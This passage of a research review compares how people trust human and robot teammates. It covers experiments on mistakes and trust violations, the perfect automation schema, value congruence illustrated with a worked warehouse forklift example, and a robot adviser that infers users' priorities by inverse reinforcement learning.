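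If the halo exists, it affects what the MvM items measure. The item "very capable of performing their job" covers more for the human driver, whose job also includes noticing a leaking drum or helping a colleague. Equal scores for the driver and the robot might then not reflect equal beliefs, which is a question of measurement invariance. The halo might also make a person's mistakes damage trust more. Workers who generalise from a driver's successes may also generalise from his failures and take a dropped pallet as a sign of poor judgement, whereas the same accident with the robot might only make them doubt its grip.

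*Mortal vs. Machine* predicts that the difference will shrink as robots learn a wider range of tasks. It leaves open whether a wider range would reduce or increase the effect of a single failure.

### Why a machine's mistake might cost more trust

The usual explanation is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines do not err. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Merritt and three colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire for it with two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. All-or-none thinking is roughly the belief that automation either works perfectly or is no good. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes the schema as high initial expectations and low forgiveness after a failure.

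A worker with this schema expects the robotic forklift never to drop a pallet, so when it does, she concludes that something is wrong with it. She expects any human driver to drop one occasionally, so she learns little about a driver who does. The argument therefore depends on people expecting more of the machine than of a person at the start, as well as reacting badly when it fails.

In an experiment by de Visser and colleagues (2016), participants guessed the next number in a pattern with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. At first they trusted the computer most and followed its advice most often. When the advice became less reliable, trust in the computer fell faster than trust in the avatar or the human. Alarcon (2021) describes the experiment in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, the final report of a project at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

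*Mortal vs. Machine* cites two works for its claim about mistakes, one of which is a 2007 review by Madhavan and Wiegmann. As Alarcon describes it, their model predicts that people will be more critical of a decision support system's failures than of a human partner's. Decision support systems are software that gives advice, so the prediction may not apply to robots that people work beside.

Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people unthinkingly apply the same social rules to computers as to each other. If so, similar mistakes should reduce trust in a computer and in a person by similar amounts. Kahn and colleagues (2012) found that people hold a robot less accountable than a human for the same behaviour, so if blame reduces trust, a mistake could reduce trust in the human more.

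### A trust game with a human or robot partner

Alarcon's project tested these predictions with a computer game called Checkmate. The participant plays a banker who lends money to a runner. The runner collects boxes in a virtual maze to earn a return on the loan, then decides how much to send back. Participants could watch the runner from above but could not see how much it earned. They believed the runner was either another person or a robot, but they were watching recordings.

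The runner played well and kept its promises for two rounds, let the participant down in the next two, and played well again in the fifth. It let participants down in one of three ways:

- Ability: it ran into buildings and searched areas that had no boxes.
- Integrity: it collected as many boxes as before but sent back less than it had promised.
- Benevolence: it mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings only the runner could keep.

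Participants got back half of their loan in all three cases, so any difference between the cases was due to the apparent reason for the loss, not its size.

The project's first study, *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues, 2021), used only a broken promise, with no explanation. It found no significant difference between a human and a humanoid robot partner in how trust changed over time.

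A later in-person study used all three violations. The robot's perceived trustworthiness fell more than the human's after violations of ability and benevolence, but not after violations of integrity. Participants reduced their lending by a similar amount for both partners. In a subsequent online study with the same violations, the human's perceived trustworthiness fell more than the robot's. The report's summary nevertheless states that the declines were greater for robots. Alarcon gives no effect sizes for any of the studies, and only total numbers of participants (953 online and 204 in person), so it is hard to judge how much weight to give either result.

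The online study also measured the perfect automation schema. Participants who scored higher on all-or-none thinking rated the robot as much less benevolent after a violation. This suggests that the schema does influence reactions to robots, but it is odd that an expectation about performance would be related to ratings of benevolence.

Alarcon's other main finding is that ability violations had the strongest effects. In an online study with only human partners, they reduced both trustworthiness and lending more than the other violations did. This may be partly because they were easier to notice. Anyone could see the runner hit a building, but to recognise selfishness, participants had to remember what a red box meant. Alarcon suspected that some had forgotten and added a reminder for later studies.

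Earlier meta-analyses, which Alarcon cites, suggest that performance may matter more for trust in robots than for trust in people. Hancock and colleagues (2020) found that factors such as failure rate were the strongest predictors of trust in robots. Colquitt and colleagues (2007) found that ability, benevolence and integrity had similar effects on trust between people.

A conference paper from the same project, *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022), does report effect sizes. In the study, 44 people played Checkmate in person with either a human or a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The paper uses partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains after setting aside what other factors explain. For ability ratings, it was 0.20 for the type of violation and practically zero for whether the partner was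 a human or a robot. Ability ratings did not fall significantly more for one partner than for the other.

After the violations, participants did lend more money to the robot than to the human (partial eta squared 0.12), the reverse of what the perfect automation schema predicts. But the robot sat on the participant's desk, moving and making sounds, while the human partner was in another room. Participants may also have wondered why a robot would need money. Alarcon and colleagues call the study underpowered, and each of its six groups had only about seven people.

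### Building with blocks in Delft

In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Guo (2026) tracked trust through a mistake and an apology. Forty people aged 18 to 27 built figures from blocks by following a teammate's spoken instructions. The teammate was a person for half of them and Navel, a humanoid robot, for the other half. Participant and teammate sat back to back.

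The teammate gave correct instructions in the first round. In the second, it left out one block and gave the wrong direction for another, then admitted fault. Before the third round, it apologised, explained the mistake and promised to be more careful. It then gave correct instructions. After each round, participants rated the teammate's benevolence and competence, and their own trusting intentions (their willingness to depend on the teammate). Overall trust is the average of these three ratings.

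| Average rating | Human, round 1 | Human, round 2 (mistake) | Human, round 3 | Robot, round 1 | Robot, round 2 (mistake) | Robot, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Competence | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Trusting intentions | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |
| Overall trust | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |

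After a mistake, overall trust fell by an estimated 1.29 points for the human and 0.34 for the robot, although Guo had predicted a larger fall for the robot. By the third round, trust in the robot was 0.48 points higher than at the start, while trust in the human was 0.18 points lower. Guo concludes that only trust in the robot fully recovered. But the 95% interval for the change in trust in the human runs from a loss of 0.55 to a gain of 0.19, so it may have fully recovered too.

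The overall scores also don't show the result that matters most for MvM, which is that competence ratings fell by almost the same amount for the human (1.98 points) and the robot (1.80). Because overall trust is a simple average, the averages in the table can be used to work out how much each component contributed to the difference between the two falls in overall trust. Competence accounts for about 7% of that difference, and benevolence and trusting intentions for nearly half each. A researcher who had used only MvM's ability items would probably have concluded that the mistake reduced trust in both about equally.

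The robot's benevolence rating rose by more than a point in the round with the mistake. Admitting fault may have made the robot seem kinder, though giving wrong instructions probably didn't. One participant liked that it "wanted to shoulder the blame". People may also have warmed to the robot as they got used to it. Everyone in the experiment experienced a mistake, so there is no comparison group to show how ratings would have changed without one.

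Participants may have started with a more favourable view of the human for reasons unrelated to robots in general. Guo recruited participants through personal networks and used friends and a sister as the human teammates. Availability and travel time also influenced who worked with which teammate, so the assignment was not fully random. The robot was slow, and people sometimes had to repeat themselves. Guo argues that these technical problems should have made trust in the robot fall more, so they cannot explain why it fell less. But they could have lowered trust in the robot from the start, leaving less room for it to fall.

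After the apology and the correct third round, participants rated the robot and the human nearly equal in competence, but their willingness to depend on the robot (trusting intentions) was still 0.75 points lower than for the human. A worker might likewise agree that the robotic forklift is once again as good as her colleague and still prefer to depend on her colleague.

### A new colleague on paper

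Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, studied trust before any mistake has happened. They asked 127 people, mostly students, to imagine working in a publishing team whose data analyst was about to be replaced. Everyone then read the same profile of the new analyst, except that for 59 of them it described the analyst as an AI agent.

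On a five-point scale, the AI's perceived trustworthiness averaged 3.75 and the human's 4.02. Affective trust, which is based on care and emotional ties, averaged 3.58 for the AI and 4.02 for the human. Both differences are moderate, at about 0.46 and 0.54 standard deviations. Cognitive trust, meaning confidence in a teammate's competence and reliability, was almost the same, at 4.24 for the AI and 4.28 for the human.

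This resembles the first round in Delft, where the robot scored much lower on benevolence but not on competence. However, the evidence that people see AI and human teammates as equally competent is weaker than it may seem. The figures are compatible with cognitive trust being up to about 0.28 points lower for the AI, which is as large as the gap in trustworthiness. The items were also about "my team members", most of whom were human in both versions of the imaginary team.

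Georganta and Ulfert found no difference in trust behaviour either, but their measure of it is doubtful. Participants chose how the team should handle two situations, such as dividing up the work for a book tour. Leaving the decision to a supervisor counted as low trust, and deciding together as high trust. Someone could trust the new analyst completely and still want a supervisor to assign the tasks. The behaviour scores also barely correlated with any of the three trust ratings (−0.07 to −0.12).

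An experiment by Xie and colleagues (2019), which Alarcon describes, gives better evidence that trust ratings and behaviour can differ. Participants did drone tasks such as searching and firefighting with a partner they believed was either a human or a robot, although both ran the same software. They reported more trust in the supposed human but did not behave differently.

### Why the results differ

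| Study | Participants and setting | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarcon, in-person study | Money game with a human or robot partner | Poor, selfish or dishonest play | Robot lost more trustworthiness after poor or selfish play; lending fell equally |
| Alarcon, online study | Same game, played online | Same | Human lost more trustworthiness |
| Alarcon and colleagues (2022) | 44 people, same game in person | Same | Ability ratings fell equally; people lent more to the robot |
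| Guo | 40 people, building task in person | Wrong instructions | Human lost more trust overall; competence ratings fell about equally |
| Georganta and Ulfert | 127 people, written scenario | Nothing | AI started lower on trustworthiness and affective trust |

The choice of questionnaire explains some of the disagreement. In the two studies that report separate ability or competence ratings for the robot and the human, those ratings fell by similar amounts for both. The results differ more on overall trustworthiness, benevolence and willingness to take a risk. But neither study is large enough to rule out a difference in ability ratings. Guo's analysis leaves a 30% probability that the robot's competence rating fell more than the human's.

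Expectations probably matter too. The perfect automation schema assumes that people start with a higher opinion of the machine, but participants in these two studies did not. Guo's participants rated the human and the robot almost equally competent after the first round, and Alarcon and colleagues found no difference between the partners before the violations. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who do expect a machine to be perfect. Guo attributes the larger loss of trust in the human to participants expecting more of the human, which made the mistake more disappointing.

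The robots' appearance may explain why people didn't expect perfection. Nao and Navel both look humanoid, and de Visser and colleagues found that trust fell most steeply for a plain computer. Alarcon's project also collected data on a Nao, a less humanlike robot and a robot arm, and its researchers expected people to lose less trust in the more humanlike ones. If they are right, people could lose more trust in a forklift without a face than these experiments suggest.

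Alarcon's in-person and online studies reached opposite results with the same game and the same violations. Online participants never shared a room with their partner, and they started with $25 instead of $50. The in-person study also compared average ratings, while the online study modelled how quickly ratings fell. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

None of the mistakes could have hurt anyone. The worst outcomes were a misplaced toy block in Delft and a smaller payment in Checkmate. *Mortal vs. Machine* points out that people are less bothered by a bug in a spreadsheet than by a wobble in a robot swinging heavy parts. Its claim about mistakes may be true of a forklift that nearly runs someone over, even if it is false of a robot that gives bad building instructions.

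Studies of robots alone confirm that the task and the history of failures affect trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again*, trust depended on the severity of both the latest failure and the one before it. Naderi and colleagues found that trust fell less after a failure when their four-legged robot was delivering something than when it was providing information. In their study, 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again after one failure, and 63% after two. These studies had no human partner making the same mistakes, so they cannot show whether participants would have been more patient with a person.

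What people learn about a mistake could also change the result. In Guo's study, the teammates admitted fault before participants rated them, which may have helped the robot more because its benevolence rating was so low to begin with. The runners in Checkmate never explained themselves, and Alarcon suggests that a broken promise affected trust in human and robot partners equally because participants didn't know the reason for it, so nothing triggered their assumptions about machines.

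People also need to know whose mistake it was. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who had support from an AI system. When the technician made errors, trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two changes differed. Still, if a driver drops a pallet while following a robot's directions, workers may blame only the driver, even if the directions were wrong.

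To find out whether the dropped pallet lowered trust in the robot more than it would have lowered trust in the driver, the manager would need ratings of both from before and after similar accidents. In the Delft study, overall trust after the mistake was 4.63 for the human and 4.42 for the robot. A survey taken only after the mistake would have found nearly equal trust in the two, although trust in the human had fallen almost four times as much as trust in the robot.

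## Value congruence: agreement on priorities and trade-offs

Ratings of ability don't capture complaints about a robot's priorities. The MvM model covers these with its second belief, value congruence. Value congruence is a reworked version of integrity, the belief that the trustee adheres to principles the trustor finds acceptable.

### Two ideas inside integrity

A trustee can fall short of that definition in two ways. Mayer and colleagues draw on the philosopher Lynne McFall, who distinguished personal integrity, which requires only sticking to a set of principles, from moral integrity, which also depends on what the principles are. Suppose one driver agrees with the worker that people matter more than pallets but forgets this whenever he falls behind schedule, while another openly and consistently puts speed first. The worker might give both a low rating for integrity, even though the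 first driver breaks principles she accepts and the second follows principles she rejects.

Mayer and colleagues recognise that the reasons can differ, but hold that only the level of perceived integrity matters for trustworthiness. That makes sense for predicting how much people will trust, but it is less helpful to a manager who has to respond to the low rating. Reminders might help the forgetful driver but would not change the other driver's priorities.

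*Mortal vs. Machine* renames integrity to emphasize whether the trustor accepts the trustee's principles. The paper's stated reason is that "integrity" suggests honesty, honour and morality, which fit robots badly, since a robot arm doesn't lie and a routing algorithm doesn't break promises. A robot also can't profess one principle and act on another, as the forgetful driver does, because it acts on whatever its software contains. If it strays from its own rules, it has a fault, which MvM can count as poor reliability.

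The company behind the robot can still fail to act on the values it claims. For Mayer and Davis, integrity covers both the values that managers espouse and whether they act on them. If a manufacturer advertises a forklift as putting safety first but ships software that prioritizes speed, the worker's value congruence rating may reflect her dislike of the priorities, but it won't show that anyone misled her. Renaming integrity "value congruence" doesn't remove the older idea completely, as some of MvM's value congruence items still cover consistent rules and agreed procedures.

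### The definition and its three parts

*Mortal vs. Machine* defines value congruence as the perception that a trustee's way of weighing evidence, constraints and objectives fits the trustor's "own hierarchy of values". It divides this into three parts:

- Criterion weighting is how much the trustee cares about one criterion compared with another, such as speed compared with safety.
- Constraint priority is which limits are absolute and which are negotiable.
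- Trade-off tolerance is the point at which giving up some of one criterion for the sake of another becomes acceptable.

One of the paper's examples is a robot that delivers drugs on a children's ward. It never gets a dose wrong, but it plans its routes for speed and ignores noise, so it keeps waking the children and the nurses override it. Another is an assembly robot that maximises output and gives little weight to how tired its human partner is getting. The right priorities also depend on the setting. The paper suggests that speed matters more than privacy for drones in a disaster, but less for drones that watch a city. A worker's ratings of a forklift in an empty warehouse may therefore be a poor predictor of how she would rate the same machine on a crowded loading dock.

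The definition mentions evidence, but none of the three parts does, so it is unclear how to classify the error of a robot that, for example, gives too little weight to a sensor reading suggesting someone is behind a pallet. The robot is weighing evidence differently from the worker, but most people would call that poor judgement of the facts, which belongs under ability.

### Two plans for one pallet

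Suppose the robotic forklift can move a pallet in two ways. Plan A takes 40 seconds and carries 3 points of injury risk on the warehouse's scale. Plan B takes 60 seconds and carries 1 point. To compare the plans, the worker and the robot each need a decision weight, which is the number of seconds that one risk point is worth. A plan's score is its time plus the decision weight multiplied by its risk, and a lower score is better.

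| Decision weight (seconds per risk point) | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the robot) | 40 + 3 × 5 = 55 | 60 + 1 × 5 = 65 | A |
| 10 | 40 + 3 × 10 = 70 | 60 + 1 × 10 = 70 | Neither |
| 15 (the worker) | 40 + 3 × 15 = 85 | 60 + 1 × 15 = 75 | B |

Plan B takes 20 seconds longer than plan A and removes 2 risk points, which is 10 extra seconds per point. Anyone willing to spend more than 10 seconds to remove a point prefers B, and anyone willing to spend only less than that prefers A. The robot picks A and carries it out exactly as planned, in 40 seconds and with the risk it had calculated. The worker objects only to the robot's priorities, since it has given her no reason to complain about its ability.

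A hard limit shows how constraint priority differs from criterion weighting. If the warehouse forbids any plan with more than 2 risk points, the robot has to choose plan B even though it still counts a risk point as only 5 seconds. The worker now agrees with its choice, but their weights differ as much as before. They would disagree again if a third plan took 48 seconds with 2 risk points. The robot would prefer the third plan because its weighted total is 58 seconds, compared with 65 for B. The worker would prefer B because her totals are 78 for the third plan and 75 for B. People with the same weights can also disagree about a limit. If a driver and a worker both count a risk point as 5 seconds, but only the worker treats the limit as absolute, the driver may choose plan A when he is late, and the worker will object.

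Trade-off tolerance is harder to separate from criterion weighting, because when every risk point is worth the same number of seconds, the weight already settles every trade-off. The two differ only if some risk points are worth more than others. Another worker might count the first two risk points as 5 seconds each and the third as 25. He would agree with the robot that the 48-second plan is better than B, but he would object to plan A, which would total 75 seconds by his count, compared with 65 for B. A manager who saw the robot and this worker agree on low-risk jobs could wrongly conclude that they agreed on everything.

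The example also shows how a performance deficit can look like a priority clash. Imagine a second robot that shares the first worker's weight of 15 but has poor sensors, and estimates the risk of plan A at 1 point when it is really 3. It calculates a cost of 55 for A and 75 for B, so it also chooses A. The worker sees both robots make the same choice, and might reasonably say that either robot's priorities differ from hers. An engineer could tell them apart by checking the estimated risk and the weight in each robot's software. A manager who relied only on the worker's answers could change a setting when the robot needs better sensors.

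### Goals, fairness, goodwill and predictability

*Mortal vs. Machine* distinguishes value congruence from goal alignment, which concerns the end state a trustee aims for. The worker and the robot may both want all the pallets in place by five o'clock with nobody hurt, but they can still disagree about whether to use plan A or plan B, since either will probably achieve that. The distinction depends on how the goal is described. If an engineer describes the robot's goal as minimising time plus weighted risk, a different weight is a different goal. Bhat (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, defines value alignment itself as "the degree of dynamic goal alignment within a task". Readers who compare studies therefore have to check what each study matched, whatever term it uses.

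*Mortal vs. Machine* says fairness concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed. Suppose the robot chooses plan B, as the worker would, but always takes a route on which the remaining risk falls on the cleaners. It trades seconds against risk points exactly as she does, and the only problem is who bears the risk. If she cares about that, fairness is one of her priorities, and she has good reason to give the robot a low rating for value congruence. Fairness and value congruence are separate only for people who don't count fairness among the things a good decision should achieve.

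The paper doesn't separate them. One of its value congruence items asks whether the trustee is fair. To show that value congruence matters, it cites reviews in which mistrust came more often from disagreements about "ethics, legality, fairness" than from inaccuracy. It also cites a review of 128 papers on human–robot collaboration that points to mental workload, the transparency of the interface and psychological safety. These findings suggest that accuracy isn't enough for trust, but they are weak evidence about decision weights in particular.

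Value congruence concerns how the trustee ranks the things at stake, which is distinct from benevolence, the trustee's goodwill toward the trustor. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager with doubtful integrity who is devoted to one employee and finds resources for her even at other people's expense. She may be sure of his goodwill but still reject the way he makes decisions and wonder how long it will be before he betrays her too. In practice, people's ratings of benevolence and value similarity overlap. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) found a correlation of 0.47 between the two when 89 people rated five AI agents.

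A trustee can also be predictable without sharing anyone's priorities. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees know he will do this, so they keep bad news from him. A forklift that always picks plan A is just as predictable. This helps the worker protect herself by staying out of the aisle for those 40 seconds, but it doesn't make her more willing to be vulnerable to the robot. For this reason, Mayer and colleagues suggest that predictability affects cooperation more than trust.

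### Why formal rules may not restore trust

The term "value congruence" is much older than MvM. In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth (1993) used it to explain why organisations that lack trust often adopt formal rules and contracts, and why these often fail to restore trust. They distinguished two dimensions of trust, task-specific reliability and value congruence, and argued that formal rules address only concerns about reliability. They illustrated the theory with organisations' responses to employees with HIV/AIDS.

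In the warehouse, a rule that all drivers must pass a yearly test could reassure a worker who doubts a driver's skill, but it would do little for one who thinks the driver sees her safety as a nuisance. He could pass the test and still resent waiting for her to move.

Sitkin and Roth, as quoted by Mayer and colleagues, define value congruence as "the compatibility of an employee's beliefs and values with the organization's cultural values". This compares the trustee with the organisation, not with the person who has to trust him. In a warehouse that prizes speed above everything, a robot that always picks plan A fits the culture perfectly, while a worker who prefers plan B does not. MvM can measure her disagreement with the robot because it compares the robot's values with hers.

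The claim about formal rules may also need to change when the trustee is a robot. If a company tells a driver to avoid plans with more than 2 risk points, he may obey but keep his old priorities, and go back to them when nobody is watching. If an engineer writes the same limit into a robot's software, it becomes one of the priorities the robot acts on. A rule can therefore resolve a priority clash with a robot in a way it can't with a person, as long as the rule is in the software and the workers believe it is. A rule that just requires monthly inspections would still address only reliability.

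### Similar values and past performance

Psychologists who study how the public reacts to hazards such as nuclear waste developed a similar distinction. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context*, proposed that people cooperate with those who manage a risk because of trust and confidence. Trust, in their sense, rests on a judgement that the other party has similar values and would act as one would oneself, while confidence rests on past performance. In a survey of 1,313 Swiss citizens about electromagnetic fields, both were linked to cooperation, such as accepting a source of these fields in the neighbourhood.

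Their "trust" is narrower than the willingness to be vulnerable that Mayer and colleagues meant, so "value-based trust" is a clearer name for it. It corresponds roughly to what MvM calls value congruence, and confidence roughly to ability. The model is asymmetrical because value-based trust influences how people interpret performance, so someone who shares a driver's values may judge the driver's mistakes less harshly.

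Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, tested what the model implies about fair procedures. They mailed questionnaires to households in Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland and received usable answers from 525 Americans and 759 Swiss. Each person read about officials deciding how strictly to control a hazard. Depending on the version, the officials consulted the public or relied on experts alone, and then chose tighter or looser controls.

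The American questionnaires covered either the depletion of natural resources such as fish stocks, which people considered morally important, or medical X-rays and radiation therapy, which mattered less to them. For natural resources, trust in the officials averaged about 3.2 out of 5 when the officials chose tighter controls and 2.6 when they chose looser ones. Consulting the public made no difference. For medical radiation, policy choice had no significant effect on trust, but consultation raised it slightly, from about 3.7 to just under 4.

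These results suggest that a fair process raises trust only when people don't care much about the outcome. The American evidence has a weak point, however, because people hardly rated consultation on natural resources as fairer than a decision by experts, so it's unsurprising that it didn't raise their trust. The Swiss survey, which is a better test, asked everyone about genetically modified food and compared people who found the issue more important with those who found it less so. Among the more concerned half, consultation raised perceived fairness from about 3.15 to 3.5, but trust stayed at about 3. Trust did vary with the outcome, at 3.3 for tighter controls and 2.7 for looser ones.

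Earle and Siegrist attribute the policy's effect to values, because a policy reveals what officials care about. But people may have liked officials who gave them the result they wanted. The trust items also covered several beliefs at once, including whether the officials were selfish and whether they would treat everyone fairly. If Earle and Siegrist are right, a warehouse manager can't expect consultation meetings to gain the trust of workers who see their safety as a moral issue while the robot keeps choosing plan A.

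An experiment offers better evidence that values and performance have separate effects. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and mining. Two advisers suggested a figure each time, one with a typical error of 5% and the other 20%. In the first 16 rounds, students saw the true figure after each estimate, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate. In the last 16, they had to decide how far to follow each adviser without this feedback.

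The students also read whether each adviser agreed with them on five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". They trusted the more accurate adviser more, and this preference was stronger when only that adviser shared their values. Both effects appeared in their trust ratings and in how closely their estimates followed the advice. Accuracy and values did not interact significantly, so there was no sign that students forgave a like-minded adviser's errors more easily.

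The separate effects are encouraging for MvM because they suggest that the two beliefs can change independently. But an adviser's opinion about money has no bearing on the death rate among scuba divers, so the students were not responding to how the advisers weighed anything relevant to the task. The students also trusted advisers of their own sex and age group more. General liking, or a feeling of belonging to the same group, could explain both results. If workers respond to robots in the same way, painting a robot in the team's colours might raise its value congruence score even though its decision weights stay the same.

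Most of the other evidence on similar values comes from surveys. In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Zürich students answered questions about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Their answers fitted a model in which shared values create trust, and trust makes a technology seem more beneficial and less risky. The causal order could be different, since people who already like nuclear power may decide that its operators share their values. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, warns that such surveys provide limited information about causes. Siegrist (2010), in *Trust and Confidence*, discusses how hard it is for researchers to distinguish the two.

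### What MvM adds to the older theories

In Earle and Siegrist's model, information about values is information about an agent, and an object without agency can provide only information about its performance. On this view, a worker who sees a robotic forklift as a mere object can be confident in it but can't share its values.

MvM avoids the question of whether a robot has agency by focusing on the robot's decisions. If a robot chooses plan A because of a weight in its software, a worker can disagree with that weight whether or not she thinks the robot holds any values. Experiments that vary a robot's weights could test whether people judge machines this way.

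MvM is also more specific than the six-item value-similarity questionnaire that Twyman and colleagues used, in which people rate, for example, whether an adviser "thinks like me" or has the "same goals as me". A worker could answer these items from a general impression of a colleague. Under MvM's definition, she would consider the trade-offs in the job itself, which a manager can address. A low rating for "thinks like me" would be little reason to reprogram a forklift, but an engineer can make it count a risk point as 15 seconds.

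This advantage depends on people answering as the definition intends, and MvM has not yet been fully validated. The newer questionnaire in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* has been validated further, although it was designed for AI systems and not for comparing people with robots. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested a pool of items with 607 users, then confirmed the structure of the resulting 13-item scale with another 259. The scale has separate subscales for value understanding (roughly, whether a system grasps the user's values) and value manifestation (whether its behaviour reflects them), while MvM covers only behaviour. A robot could have an accurate record of the worker's preference for plan B and still choose A because it was following the warehouse's instructions, and she might find that more objectionable than if the robot had no information about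 what she wanted.

### When matching a worker's priorities is the wrong aim

The definition of value congruence assumes that the worker has a hierarchy of values to compare with the robot's. She may not know how much weight she gives each value, and a study by Mehrotra and colleagues shows how hard it can be to find out by asking. Participants first completed a standard questionnaire that ranked ten values, such as security, self-direction and power. The researchers then created five AI agents for each person. One promoted the person's two highest-ranked values, the next promoted the third and fourth, and so on. Each agent gave advice on entering a building to rescue a hostage, and participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

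People gave higher trust ratings to agents whose values they saw as similar to their own, with a correlation of 0.46. But they saw the agents built from their third and fourth values as more similar to them than those built from their top two. People's general values may be a poor guide to what they want in a hostage rescue, or the agents' short pieces of advice may have expressed some values more clearly than others. The researchers had to replace their intended ranking of the agents with participants' own ratings of similarity, so the study can't show whether sharing values caused the trust.

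MvM can work even if people don't know their weights, because a worker only has to recognise that she dislikes the robot's choices. But a low rating on a seven-point scale doesn't give an engineer any number to use in fixing the problem. Her choices between plans would give the engineer a range. If she prefers plan B to plan A, a risk point is worth more than 10 seconds to her. If she also prefers B to the 48-second plan with 2 risk points, it must be worth more than 12. A series of such choices would narrow the range further.

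People may also want a trustee to have different priorities from their own. Suppose the warehouse installs a separate safety system that can overrule the robot and counts each risk point as 60 seconds. Given a choice between plan B and a plan that takes 90 seconds with no risk, the worker would choose B, because it totals 75 seconds under her weights. The safety system would choose the slower plan, because B totals 120 seconds under its weights. She might trust this system more than one that shared her weights, since she knows she gets careless towards the end of a shift. Similarly, patients may want a surgeon who is more cautious about infection than they are.

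The older definition of integrity fits this case better because it requires only that the trustor find the trustee's principles acceptable. The worker can accept a very cautious safety system without being that cautious herself. MvM's definition requires the system's weights to cohere with her values. She could argue that they do, because she values having someone else be careful for her. But if she took a question about similar priorities literally, she would give the system a low rating, and the manager might then make it less cautious, against her wishes. Bhat similarly questions the assumption in earlier research on value alignment that a robot should always match its user.

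Sharing a user's priorities doesn't make a robot safe for anyone else. If a reckless driver and a robot both count a risk point as 5 seconds, he may give it the top score for value congruence even though they both endanger everyone in the aisle. The Zürich survey suggests that he may also underestimate the harm the robot could do, if shared values do make a technology seem less risky. *Mortal vs. Machine* describes a planner for self-driving cars in which giving extra weight to the vulnerability of cyclists and pedestrians halved the predicted harm, without better sensors. Those weights protect people outside the car, and a passenger who is late for work might not agree with them.

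The people around a robot may also disagree with each other. If one worker counts a risk point as 5 seconds and another as 15, no single weight can match both. At the average of 10, the robot has no preference between plans A and B. A hard limit of 2 risk points would rule out plan A whatever weight the robot used, and would also protect people who never fill in a questionnaire. However, the first worker, who cares more about speed, would then have a reason to rate the robot lower.

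## Experiments on robots whose priorities differ from the user's

Suppose the manager makes the robotic forklift give more weight to risk, so that it chooses the slower, safer plan the worker prefers. Would the worker trust it more? Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang studied a similar question with a robot that gives advice. They expressed its priorities as numbers and had one version adopt the priorities of the person it was advising.

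### A robot adviser with explicit weights

In their video game, a soldier searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. Before each site, a drone scans it and reports the chance that a gunman is inside. The adviser then recommends either sending in an armoured robot or going in without it. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds. Going in without it saves that time, but the soldier loses 5 points of health if a gunman is inside. The participant always makes the final decision and rates their trust only in the adviser.

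*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes the adviser's priorities with two weights, one for health and one for time, which add up to 1. An action's total loss is the health weight times the health lost plus the time weight times the time lost. The adviser tries to keep this loss low over the whole mission, taking into account that the participant may ignore its advice. Bhat and colleagues assume that the participant also has a pair of weights, which may differ from the adviser's.

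The team also ran a computer simulation of the task, in which an injury and a trip by the armoured robot each carried a penalty of 10 units before weighting. The expected penalties at a site with a 70% chance of a gunman are as follows.

| Health weight | Going in without the armoured robot | Sending the armoured robot | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Going in without it |
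| 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 × 0.7 = 3.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Going in without it |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 10 × 0.7 = 4.9 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Sending it |

An adviser with a health weight of 0.5 would therefore give advice that a participant with a weight of 0.7 dislikes. If the chance of a gunman were only 30%, the participant's expected loss from going in without the armoured robot would drop to 2.1, less than the loss of 3 from sending it, and she would agree with the adviser.

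### Inferring a person's weights from her choices

The adviser cannot see the participant's weights, so it estimates them with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a set of rewards and looks for the actions that earn the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from somebody's actions and looks for the rewards that would explain them. In this game, it works in four steps:

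1. The adviser starts with a prior, which is a probability for each health weight the participant might have.
2. For each possible weight, it calculates how likely she would be to follow its recommendation. The model assumes that she follows it with a probability equal to her current trust, on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise she decides for herself, and usually picks the action that is better under her own weights.
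3. Once she has chosen, the adviser raises the probability of the weights that made her choice likely and lowers the probability of the others.
4. It takes the average of the new probabilities as its estimate and moves on to the next site.

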